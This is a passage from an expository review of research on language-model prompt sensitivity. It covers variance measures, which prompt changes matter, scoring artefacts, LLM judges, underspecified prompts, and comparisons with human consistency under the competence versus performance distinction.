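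Two models can both average 50% even if one's results depend only on the question and the other's only on the prompt. Suppose the first model always gets the same half of the questions right, whatever the prompt. Its question averages are all 1 or 0, each 0.5 away from the overall average, so V_item is 0.5² = 0.25. No answer changes between prompts, so V_prompt is 0. The second model gets every question right under half of the prompts and wrong under the other half. Its question averages are all 0.5, so V_item is 0. Every question contributes 0.5 × 0.5 to V_prompt, so V_prompt is 0.25.

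The brittleness score is the share of total variance that comes from V_prompt, so it would be 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. It was about a half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. Total variance is small when accuracy is high, so a quarter of it can be a small amount. At 80% accuracy, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and a quarter of that is 0.04. A model would reach this figure if 16% of its answers were right under half the prompts and wrong under the other half, and the rest never changed.

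V_prompt is also an upper bound on the effect of the prompt. The researchers ran each version of a question only once, so V_prompt includes any variation between runs as well as the effect of the prompt. Suppose a model picks its answer to a question at random and is right half the time, regardless of the prompt. Across 20 prompts it will be right about 10 times, and V_prompt will include that variation even though the prompts didn't cause it. Running each prompt several times would reveal this randomness. The researchers reduced the variation between runs for Claude Opus 4.5 by setting its sampling randomness to zero, but they could not measure what remained.

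The measure also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, because the score stays at 0. Its value depends on which prompt changes the researchers chose, and a harsher set would raise every model's V_prompt. Readers can therefore use the scores to compare models within this study, but not as a fixed property of any model.

V_prompt also doesn't show whether the same prompts work for every question. If they do, the second invented model will score 100% under half of the prompts and 0% under the others. If each question has its own set of working prompts, the model could score 50% under every prompt. V_prompt is 0.25 in both cases, but an evaluator who compares scores between prompts, as most of the studies above do, would see a spread of 100 points in the first case and none in the second.

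Sadrieh measured how often the second situation arises. For each question he took the gap between the best and worst prompt, averaged these gaps, and compared the result with the gap between the best and worst prompt for the whole dataset:

interaction share = 1 − (gap for the whole dataset / average gap per question)

When the prompt changes, some of the movement on individual questions cancels out in the total score. The share that cancels is 0% if the same prompts are best and worst for every question, and it approaches 100% if each question has its own best and worst prompts. It averaged 54% across 11 datasets and four small open models, and exceeded 70% on two kinds of task. Spreads in total scores therefore understate how often a model changes its answer to a particular question. These results also give little reason to expect that one good prompt will work for everything.

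### Which changes matter most

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared seven kinds of change on the same questions, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They measured consistency, which is the share of prompt versions that produce the model's most common answer to a question. Sampling randomness was off. For questions with a correct answer, the results were:

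| Change | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.49 |
| Option labels | 0.83 |
| Layout and punctuation | 0.87 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.94 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.94 |
| Synonyms | 0.94 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.94 |

The 0.49 figure for option order may overstate the effect. If Mercury moves from B to C, a model that keeps choosing Mercury has to change its letter, so the researchers must match answers by content. *Brittlebench* describes doing this for changed labels but doesn't say whether it was also done for shuffled options. If the researchers compared letters, even a perfect model would look inconsistent. Other studies that *Brittlebench* cites also found that option order affects scores, so the effect is probably real.

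The rest of the table fits the other recent evidence reasonably well. Changes to how the options and fields appear do more harm than changes to the wording. In *Brittlebench*, too, paraphrasing lowered scores little or not at all for every model except GPT-5. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have made some questions easier by putting them into more standard language. By contrast, Mizrahi and colleagues found unstable rankings when they paraphrased instructions, rather than questions, for older and mostly smaller models. But Kamal and colleagues also paraphrased instructions, and their models usually kept the same answer.

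Spelling seems to be an exception, since misspellings hardly changed scores in Kamal and colleagues' study but consistently lowered them in *Brittlebench*. The amount of misspelling probably explains most of the difference. Kamal and colleagues introduced small spelling mistakes that kept the text readable, while *Brittlebench* could misspell half the words. When the Meta researchers added more typos to prompts for two large open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily. Extra spaces and line breaks showed no such trend, and quotation marks did the most harm in large numbers.

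Consistency also varies with the type of question. Kamal and colleagues found an average consistency of 0.79 on political and social surveys, which have no correct answers, and 0.85 on factual questions. The gap was widest when they changed the order of the options. If researchers ask a model for its opinion only once, with the options in one order, its answer may therefore reflect a preference for a position on the list.

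### Training models to ignore the prompt's form

If a model is sensitive to the form of a prompt, developers could try to fix this by training it on each task in many forms. Su and colleagues tried the simplest version, fine-tuning a small Llama model with randomly varied separators, but it didn't help. They suspected this was because their training data contained no prompts with solved examples.

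Sadrieh, in a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, suggests why such training can work poorly. At each step, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment for each parameter. When a batch contains several phrasings of the same question, ordinary training averages their gradients. He found that for 57% of the parameters in a small Llama model, at least two phrasings produced adjustments in opposite directions. These adjustments partly cancelled, and the average shrank by about a fifth.

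His remedy is to settle the conflict separately for each parameter. One version works in three steps:

1. Discard the smallest 20% of the adjustments from each phrasing.
2. Add up the remaining adjustments to find which direction has more weight behind it.
3. Average only the adjustments that point in that direction.

Sadrieh trained models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others that contained new kinds of tasks. In the two smallest models, with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, the method nearly halved the variation in performance on each question across phrasings, with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary training on many phrasings raised accuracy more but did not reliably reduce the variation. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, he trained only a small set of added parameters, and stability did not clearly improve. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would work on a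 frontier model.

### The newest models

Sensitivity to layout has probably shrunk in the best models. In 2023, the median spread across formats was 7.5 points, while padding lowers the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by less than 2 points on average. The comparison is loose because the studies used different questions and padding is only one kind of formatting change. Badly garbled words still lower these two models' scores as much as they lower those of far weaker models. Rare collapses like GPT-4o's with the question mark are harder to track, since an evaluator finds them only by trying the character that causes them.

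For models released since then, the nearest evidence comes from a test of reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, some in text and some with pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they got at least one version right in every family. But when they had to succeed consistently within a family, their average fell to 86%. The best of them reached 92%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies that model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

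Mistakes scattered at random would account for much of that fall. A model that makes such mistakes and is right 97% of the time would get four questions in a row right 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. The observed average is only slightly lower, so the models need not be especially sensitive to how a question appears. According to Faisal, the versions can also differ in their objects or layout, not only their wording. A picture with more mugs, for example, may be harder to count.

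Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped far less on visual questions than on those with text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues also found much larger gaps among weaker models. In the worst case, a model answered at least one version correctly in nearly every family, but was consistently correct in only 19% of them.

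## How much of the movement comes from scoring and unclear instructions?

A scoring artefact or an unclear prompt can change a model's score even if the model understands the questions equally well each time. Several studies have tried to estimate how much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from these two causes.

### How a correct answer gets marked wrong

Take the planet question in its letter format, and suppose the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. A model trained for conversation may be about to write "The planet with the shortest year is Mercury." In that case nearly all the probability goes to "The", and the letters share what little is left. In this invented example, the remaining 0.2% goes to other words:

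| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| The | 0.990 |
| A | 0.004 |
| B | 0.003 |
| C | 0.0005 |
| D | 0.0005 |

The evaluator ignores "The" and compares only the four letters. A has the highest probability, so the evaluator records Venus and marks the answer wrong. Part of A's lead may come from grammar, since "A" can also begin a sentence. If 0.003 of A's 0.004 belongs to sentences such as "A possible answer is Mercury", only 0.001 supports option A, and the evaluator should have recorded B. Rescaling the four probabilities to sum to 1 hides the problem, because it turns A's 0.004 into 0.5.

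Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, found that an option letter was Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. Gemma-2-9B scored 33.9% on MMLU when they compared letter probabilities, and 70.2% after they added a request to answer only with one of the options. The request adds no subject knowledge, so it probably helped by moving the model's answer to the first token, which was the one being scored. But the same request lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's score from 65.1% to 58.1%.

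The probabilities a model gives to answer letters can be informative even when they are tiny. On one set of science questions, a letter was Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token only 2.4% of the time, yet choosing the most probable answer letter gave an accuracy of 97.1%. But evaluators can't rely on the letters being ranked correctly when the model is unlikely to begin with any of them.

Letting the model write its answer creates a different problem, since a program then has to recognise the answer. One common score counts the words that an answer shares with the reference answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, give the example of a model that writes "Fifty years" when the reference is "50 years". Half of the model's words appear in the reference (precision), and half of the reference's words appear in the answer (recall), so the combined score is:

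F1 = 2 × (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

The answer is entirely right and gets half marks.

For multiple-choice questions, scoring programs often search a model's output for a set phrase. *ABCD* (2026) reports that a search for "answer is" succeeded on more than 95% of outputs for most models, but on only about 70–80% for two DeepSeek models. When its other searches fail, the usual scoring program for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with options labelled A to J, takes the last standalone letter from A to J as the answer. That letter can be the word "I", so the program could score "Mercury, I think" as option I.

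Scoring errors can add to measured prompt sensitivity because a scorer fails more often with some prompts than with others. If it failed equally often with every prompt, it would lower all the scores and create little sensitivity. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared several scoring methods with human readers. Agreement between scoring by probabilities and the human readers was 74.7 out of 100 when the prompt left the form of the answer open, 90.4 when it included solved examples, and 94.1 when it prescribed a format. Switching between such prompts therefore also changes how accurate the scoring is.

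*My Answer is C* (2024) had already found that first-token scores often don't match what a model goes on to write, and that they are more sensitive to prompt format than written answers are. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more stable than first-token scores when the prompt changed. The exception was a Mistral model whose first token matched its written answer, and there the two were about equally stable.

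### Marking by meaning

Hua and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale, with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates per benchmark. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were commercial models from OpenAI and Google. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the templates varied the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the requested reply format. The researchers turned off sampling randomness.

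The researchers then scored the models in two ways. They used the conventional method, which compares option probabilities on multiple-choice questions and applies fixed rules to written answers. They also gave the question, the reference answer and the reply to a second language model, known as a judge, and asked it whether the reply matched the reference answer. The judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash.

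On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to 90% across the 12 templates when scored by option probabilities. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points. With the judge, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. That average is about the same as the best score from the option probabilities, which suggests that Gemma-2 could answer most of the questions correctly under every template and that the conventional scorer often missed the correct answers.

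The templates help to explain why. Five of the 12 include an instruction to reply in a set form, such as "The answer is [choice]." A model that follows this instruction begins with "The", so a scorer that checks for an option label at the start of the reply penalises it.

Rankings became steadier too. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the models' orders under every pair of templates. The averages for the four open models were:

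| Benchmark | Option probabilities | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The improvement is large everywhere, but at a correlation of 0.50 the order of the models still often changes. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.90 for GPQA Diamond with the judge, but that figure includes the three commercial models, for which the paper has no option-probability scores. This makes 0.50 the fairer number to compare with 0.15. The 0.90 is probably higher because strong models are easy to rank above weak ones.

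A judge is not always necessary, because fixed rules work well when they can recognise different ways of writing the same answer. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the conventional scorer simplified each expression and checked whether it was equivalent to the reference answer. With both this scorer and the judge, the rank correlation was 0.96 and scores varied little across templates.

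Hua and colleagues also tried two older models. With the judge, the standard deviation of Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 14 points to 2, and its average rose from 37% to 56%. For an early Mistral model, the deviation fell from 4 points to 1. Scoring therefore probably inflated some of the spreads reported in 2023 and 2024. It may not explain the 76-point spread that Sclar and colleagues found, which came from a different model, different tasks and prompts with solved examples.

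The two methods differ in more than how they mark answers. Option probabilities measure the model's preference before it writes anything, whereas the judge marks a finished reply. The researchers told the judge to ignore explanations, so they evidently expected some replies to contain them. A model that works through a question before choosing may choose better, so some of the gain in stability may come from letting the model write rather than from fairer marking of the same choice.

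### Stable totals and unstable answers

Low variation does not prove that a judge is right, because a judge that accepted every answer would show no prompt sensitivity. To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark 3,600 answers, which one model gave to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Agreement between the judge and the students' majority verdict was 0.92 overall and 0.98 on ARC-Challenge, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was lowest, at 0.67, on questions about stories, where the students also disagreed more among themselves.

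The students' marks also show how often the correctness of an answer depended on the template:

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
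| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |

The paper takes these figures as further evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but 52% is weak support for that claim. On the other 48%, or 24 of the 50 GPQA questions, Gemma-2 was right under at least one template and wrong under at least one other. One differing verdict out of 12 is enough to put a question in this group, so the figure doesn't mean that half the answers change whenever the prompt does. Still, people marked these answers, so poor answer extraction can't explain the changes in correctness.

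A stable average can easily hide such flips. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and on 480 of them the model has a 50% chance of being right under any given template, independently of the other questions. The standard deviation of the total score from those flips is:

√(480 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 1,000 ≈ 0.011

The score would change by only about one point between templates, even though the template decided the outcome on nearly half of the questions. Sadrieh found the same effect, where changes on individual questions partly cancel in the total.

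The GPQA result fits both readings. Gemma-2 is a small model and these questions are very hard, so it may be choosing almost at random on many of them, and a slight change in the prompt could then change its answer. On ARC-Challenge, where it is right about 90% of the time, the verdict changed on only 7 of the 50 questions. Rewording a prompt may mostly change single answers on questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time, though six samples of 50 questions can't establish that.

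### Judges are sensitive to prompts too

A judge is a language model with a prompt of its own, so using one might only move the sensitivity from the model being tested to the model doing the marking. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, raise this objection to Hua and colleagues directly. They gave 880 items to 25 judges, wording the instruction in two ways. One version asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". They also repeated the identical instruction, because a judge sometimes disagrees with itself even then. The cost of rewording is the difference between the two rates of agreement:

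cost = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two identical runs

Averaged over the judges whose repeated runs agreed closely enough, the results were:

| Judge's task | Cost of rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | −5.7 |
| Choose the response that people preferred | −4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | −3.4 |

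After allowing for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, the researchers found that only the first two losses were clearly larger than the 2 points they regarded as practically important. Much of the coherence result comes from the five-point scale, which gives verdicts many chances to move by one step. When the researchers merged the ratings into high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points.

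This is a serious warning for anyone who uses a judge to rate the quality of essays or summaries. It applies less to Hua and colleagues' results, because their judge had the easier task of checking whether a reply matched a correct answer it was given. The judges in *JudgeSense* had no reference answer. Hua and colleagues also kept the judge's instruction the same while they varied the tested model's template. A different instruction might have raised or lowered the scores, but it wouldn't explain why the scores barely changed between templates.

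They also repeated the ARC-Challenge analysis with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The averages and deviations hardly changed for six of the seven models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's deviation fell from 2.0 points when it judged its own answers to 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them, so most of its apparent prompt sensitivity came from the judge.

Judge models can also hide errors. Molfese and colleagues found that models used to extract answers sometimes missed contradictions within a reply, or solved the question themselves instead of reporting the tested model's choice. A judge that solves the question itself will produce high, stable scores, so the strongest support for Hua and colleagues comes from the students rather than the second judge.

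### Prompts that leave out the task

Even perfect scoring can't make up for a prompt that never states the task. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that many studies of prompt sensitivity use such prompts, which they call underspecified. In one of their examples, a film review is followed by "All in all, the film was", and the evaluator checks whether the model gives more probability to "positive" or to "negative". But a reader who fully understood the review would be more likely to continue with "great" or "dull".

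They compared ten such minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and, in nearly every case, the permitted answers. These details change a prompt's meaning by adding information that the model needs, so the relevant measure is how much scores vary within each set. The table shows mean accuracy ± standard deviation across the ten prompts in each set. The models are base models, scored by the probabilities they assign to the answer labels.

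| Task | Model | Minimal prompts (%) | Full instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.6 ± 14.4 | 57.0 ± 0.6 |
| Film reviews | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2 ± 7.3 | 85.4 ± 4.3 |
| Film reviews | Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 ± 5.1 | 77.6 ± 11.9 |
| Film reviews | Llama 2 13B | 75.6 ± 5.8 | 71.7 ± 10.1 |
| News topics | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.4 ± 5.3 | 62.9 ± 5.0 |
| News topics | Llama 3.2 3B | 66.7 ± 11.0 | 42.9 ± 7.6 |

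Full instructions removed nearly all of Llama 3.1's variation on MMLU. But they made the other two models less accurate and less stable on film reviews, and lowered the accuracy of all three base models on news topics. Unclear prompts therefore explain part of the sensitivity, but how much depends on the task and the model.

Training a model to follow instructions made a further difference. When base Llama 3.1 had to write its verdict on a film review, it scored 4% with minimal prompts because it usually carried on describing the film. With full instructions it averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 21 points. The version trained to follow instructions scored 91% with the same prompts, and its standard deviation was just over 1 point. Pecher and colleagues warn that its training data may have included this dataset.

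The minimal prompts often gave the labels almost no probability. For news topics, each label's probability averaged between 0.00005 and 0.00025 in base Llama 3.1. Llama 3.2 still reached 82.6% on film reviews with average label probabilities below 0.005, so Pecher and colleagues' results don't fully support their description of choices based on such small numbers as more or less random. Prompts that gave the labels more probability tended to score higher, but the correlation ranged from 0.76 for Llama 3.1 to 0.34 for Llama 2.

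They also looked at what the models had computed before producing an output. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns its input into a new list of numbers. For every layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the correct label from those numbers. Probes on the middle layers did well with both kinds of prompt. Full instructions usually improved them only slightly, though the improvement was larger for Llama 3.1 on MMLU. Llama 2 was the exception, as its probes got worse much earlier and stayed near chance on MMLU.

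The probes' accuracy fell from the middle layers onward and was close to chance in the last layers. Pecher and colleagues conclude that the models can solve the tasks internally, and that the damage from underspecified prompts occurs near the output. The similar results in the middle layers support the first conclusion, because whatever the probes detected was there under either prompt. The decline in the last layers is harder to interpret. With full instructions, Llama 3.1 classified 85% of film reviews correctly, and it computed those choices from its last layer. If the probes also failed there under full instructions, as the paper's description implies, they missed information that was still present.

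### Why damaged text still does harm

Differences in the kinds of change tested explain much of the apparent conflict between the result from Hua and colleagues and recent reports of brittleness, such as *ReliableEval* (2025), which finds substantial prompt sensitivity in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates reword the instruction and relabel the options, but leave the question itself clean. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrasing did little harm to most models, while garbled words hurt all of them and padding hurt some of them badly. Hua and colleagues did not test typos or padding, so a model could do well in their study and badly in *Brittlebench*.

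Poor marking can't explain all of the damage from garbled words. Claude Opus 4.5 still lost accuracy when the researchers excluded replies from which a program could not extract an answer, and code with garbled words copied into it fails no matter who marks it. It is less clear whether poor marking explains the losses from padding. The models had to reply with an option letter, and extra line breaks might change how a reply begins without changing which answer the model prefers. A judge model or a person would have to read the replies to find out.

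### What is left for the two readings

Some of the most striking evidence for brittleness comes from faulty scoring. A 65-point spread in option probabilities doesn't show shallow competence if the model's written answers are right 90% of the time under every template. Neither do rankings that reverse when letters are replaced with numbers, if the reversal disappears once someone reads the answers.

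The hidden-capacity reading loses evidence too. If Gemma-2-9B would have written the right answers anyway, the better prompt that raised its MMLU score from 33.9% to 70.2% brought out no ability that the first one had suppressed. An evaluator who counts such gains as elicitation will overestimate how much more ability better prompting can bring out.

Unclear instructions are harder to count as evidence for either side. Users do write vague prompts, and a sceptic can fairly expect a capable assistant to work out what they want. But a model that completes "All in all, the film was" with "great" has understood the sentence and failed only at a labelling task that the prompt didn't mention. The cases left to explain are those where the prompt states the task, someone has checked the scoring, and the answer still changes. These include the 24 GPQA questions and at least part of the damage from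 garbled words.

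## Why do sceptics read it as shallow competence?

The main argument for the brittleness reading has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Anyone who grasps a task gives the same answers when a change to the prompt leaves the task the same.
2. Language models give different answers after such changes.
3. So language models do not grasp the task.
4. So their correct answers come from surface features of the prompt.

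The 2025 study of time limits argued this way. Step 3 follows from the premises, but step 4 needs more support. In the invented planet test, the model does well with the number format even though that format gives no hint of the answers. A sceptic therefore needs a more specific claim, such as that a familiar format helps the model match the question to similar training text. The model might also understand some questions and guess at others, in which case a new format would mostly change the guesses.

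Faulty scoring and unclear instructions explain some, but not all, of the evidence for premise 2. Premise 1 applies to people as well as models, so researchers can test it on people.

### Do people give the same answers?

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend partly on the wording of a question and the order of the options. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and models the same altered instructions for tasks that included rating a text's offensiveness with one of five labels and naming the emotion in a text. Each task had a basic instruction and nine variations. Ten people answered each combination of text and instruction, and each person saw only one version of the instruction per task. Five open models answered 100 times each, with sampling randomness switched on. The researchers measured how far each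 variation shifted the distribution of answers from the one under the basic instruction.

The average shift was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. People appear more brittle by this measure, but most of the 0.32 is probably noise. With only ten answers per text, two groups would differ somewhat even if they had identical instructions. Changing "or" to "and" in the list of labels, which can hardly matter, shifted people's offensiveness ratings by 0.31, while replacing the labels with a seven-point scale shifted them by 0.35.

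Li and colleagues therefore also tested whether people's answers changed by more than chance would explain. The table gives the result for seven of the changes, next to the average shift across the five models.

| Change to the instruction | Offensiveness: models' shift | Offensiveness: people changed? | Emotion: models' shift | Emotion: people changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different set of labels | 0.33 | Yes | 0.42 | Yes |
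| Request for a confidence score | 0.35 | Yes | 0.16 | No |
| Labels in a different order | 0.27 | Yes | 0.21 | No |
| Misspelled labels | 0.23 | No | 0.25 | Yes |
| Labels in capital letters | 0.25 | No | 0.15 | No |
| Request to be careful | 0.09 | No | 0.07 | Yes |
| Different conjunction | 0.06 | No | 0.03 | No |

People's answers changed detectably in eight of the 18 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about one. Some of these changes don't threaten premise 1, because new labels, a new scale or added definitions alter what people are being asked. But reversing the order of the labels or misspelling them leaves the task the same, and each changed people's answers on one of the two tasks. According to the paper's abstract, people still coped better than models with misspellings and reversed labels. Capital letters were the clearest case of a change that affected only the models.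 A request to be careful changed people's answers about emotions but hardly affected the models.

Premise 1 is therefore false if it means that people who understand a task never change their answers, but it might still be true that they rarely do. We can't tell from this study how rarely, because its questions have no right answers. Two people can understand the instruction and still disagree about whether a text is offensive, and a small nudge may change a judgement that was already close. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison on more objective tasks. They also suspect that some people stopped reading the instruction after the first few texts, which would make people seem more consistent than they are.

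### Slips of the tongue

The distinction between competence and performance explains how someone can grasp a task and still get it wrong. Noam Chomsky introduced it in the 1960s to separate what speakers know about their language from how they use that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim". A listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses also knows how clauses work, but runs out of working memory. An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge. If premise 1 is about competence, the sceptic has to show that a changed answer was more than a slip before it can refute competence.

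Firestone, a psychologist who works on vision, argued that researchers should draw the same distinction for machines. He recommends removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the failure persists. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so poor control of their hands had been hiding what they knew. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who picked up some words but never mastered the grammar, so the failure persisted even without that obstacle.

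Image classifiers, Firestone's main concern, have made some errors that the test conditions help explain and others that they apparently don't. One classifier labelled a meaningless striped pattern a crossword puzzle, which no person would do unprompted. But the program had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people given the same kind of list agreed with it more often than chance would predict. In another experiment, nine classifiers performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People find this task trivial, and Firestone found no obstacle that would explain the classifiers' failure.

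Researchers also tend to be more generous to human subjects than to models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Andrew Lampinen has pointed out that people in experiments may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models face the same questions zero-shot. Putting a few solved examples in a model's prompt may therefore only give it the kind of help that human subjects already had. Millière and Rathkopf complain that psychologists use the distinction between competence and performance both to discount lucky successes and to excuse unlucky failures, while people who study language models use it almost exclusively to discount successes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against counting machines' mistakes but not people's, and so comparing machines with an inflated idea of human competence.

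A dispute involving Gary Marcus shows how much the human baseline can matter. In 2024 Marcus, Vittoria Dentella and others reported that people answered about 90% of a set of short comprehension questions correctly and did better than the models tested. In one item, Cleo kisses Alice, Mary kisses both of them, and the question is whether anyone kissed Mary. The expected answer is no. For *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (2026), Rakshit, Hu and colleagues gave the questions to 120 new people. Those who could reread the statements scored 85%, and those who saw the question only after the statements disappeared scored 73%. People did worse on questions about kissing, hugging and greeting, presumably because they assumed that such gestures are returned. The models from the original study still scored lower than people who could reread, but OpenAI's newer o1-mini and GPT-5 scored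 higher than both groups.

Some sceptics also count unstable answers to repeated questions against the models. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* reported that models gave inaccurate and unstable answers, with a bias towards "yes", when judging whether sentences were grammatical. It concluded that the results challenge claims of human-like language ability. Rakshit and colleagues consider this way of comparing the reliability of people and models unhelpful, because a model may respond as though its first answer was wrong when a question is repeated in the same conversation, while people in an online experiment probably realise that the repetition is automatic.

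Sceptics can accept all of this and reply that people make mistakes, but not because of a separator or a space. A question mark between the solved examples made GPT-4o's score collapse, and it is hard to imagine a law student's marks falling like that. Limited memory explains why listeners lose track of nested clauses, but not why stray punctuation would make an expert forget the law. Li and colleagues did not try new separators or extra spaces on people, but the closest changes they did try, capital letters and a different conjunction, had no detectable effect.

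The best answer to the sceptic is that a separator does a different job for a model than for a person. A person sees a page layout, but a model receives one long string of tokens and has to work out where each example ends. Firestone describes a similar case in vision. Alterations to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Researchers put a simulated retina in front of several classifiers to filter out the fine detail. The alterations that still worked were visible to people, and people who glimpsed an altered cat tended to call it a dog too. So some of the difference between people and classifiers had come from the eye rather than the mind.

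But an obstacle excuses a model's failure only if the model succeeds once the obstacle is removed. Otherwise, any failure could be blamed on performance rather than competence. Su and colleagues came close to testing this when they told Llama-3.1-70B which character separated the examples in its prompt. Its score rose sharply on a common-sense test but barely on school science questions, so unclear boundaries between examples excuse some of its failures but probably not all.

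### Instructions that meant nothing

If models respond to surface features and not to meaning, as step 4 says, they should also fail to react when the meaning of an instruction changes. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this with pairs of sentences. The model had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first. They wrote more than 30 templates of several kinds:

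- Good instructions asked, for example, whether the first sentence justifies saying the second.
- Misleading instructions asked about something else, such as whether the text was sports news.
- Irrelevant templates contained a remark with no bearing on the task, such as a tip about boiling fish flakes for stock.

They tried these on models of up to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3, usually with 4 to 256 solved examples. The models learned the task as fast with irrelevant remarks as with good instructions. Most models did better with good instructions than with at least one type of misleading template, but they often did about as well with another type.

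T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, was tested without any solved examples. It scored 78% when the template asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the good instructions. Every sentence in the test was grammatical, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered "yes" each time and scored 52.7%, the share of sentence pairs for which "yes" was correct. Across all the templates, however, T0++ did better with good instructions than with any other kind.

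Webson and Pavlick found that the permitted answers mattered more than the instructions. Models learned much faster when they had to reply "yes" or "no" than when they had to reply "agree" or "disagree", although the pairs are synonymous here. A misleading instruction with "yes" and "no" often beat a good instruction with "cat" and "dog". Models fit the sceptic's description well if their performance depends heavily on the choice between synonyms but barely changes when the instruction describes a different task. Webson and Pavlick concluded that their results cast major doubt on whether models understand instructions as people do.

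Two features of the study weaken that conclusion. First, solved examples also show what the task is, so a model that has seen 32 of them may not need the instruction. This objection does not apply to the T0++ result. Second, Webson and Pavlick had only assumed how people would behave, which affects the T0++ result too. They found it difficult to imagine a person scoring 72% on such a subtle task when the only guidance was a remark that inflections are annoying and that Middle English luckily got rid of most of them.

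Two years later, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested people in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* They collected 597 responses online and excluded 93 participants who had answered too quickly. With the remark about Middle English, people scored 79%, T0++ 83% and GPT-4 75% on the same items. The researchers had chosen easy pairs of sentences this time, so the 79% isn't directly comparable with the 72%. Still, without a usable instruction, both people and models evidently tend to answer whether the second sentence follows from the first.

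People and most of the models responded differently to misleading instructions. Webson and colleagues picked sentence pairs for which the stated task and the original task, judging whether the second sentence followed from the first, had opposite answers. In one pair, the first sentence was that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the second was that a female rabbit is called a buck. The second doesn't follow from the first, but they share many words, so the right answer was yes when the instruction was to judge whether they shared words. People usually followed the instruction. The instruction-trained models T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to judge whether the second sentence followed, regardless of the instruction, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was closer to people overall but erratic. It never followed one instruction to judge whether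 two sentences had the same meaning, though people always did.

The finding about irrelevant instructions therefore applies to people too, so it is no longer evidence of a failure specific to machines. The finding about misleading instructions held for the models of 2021 and 2022 but was already weaker for GPT-4, and neither finding is good evidence about the models of 2026.

### Ordinary prompts

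Sceptics have another argument that does not depend on whether models understand anything. Users write ordinary prompts, not the best one an evaluator could find, so what matters to them is the expected score:

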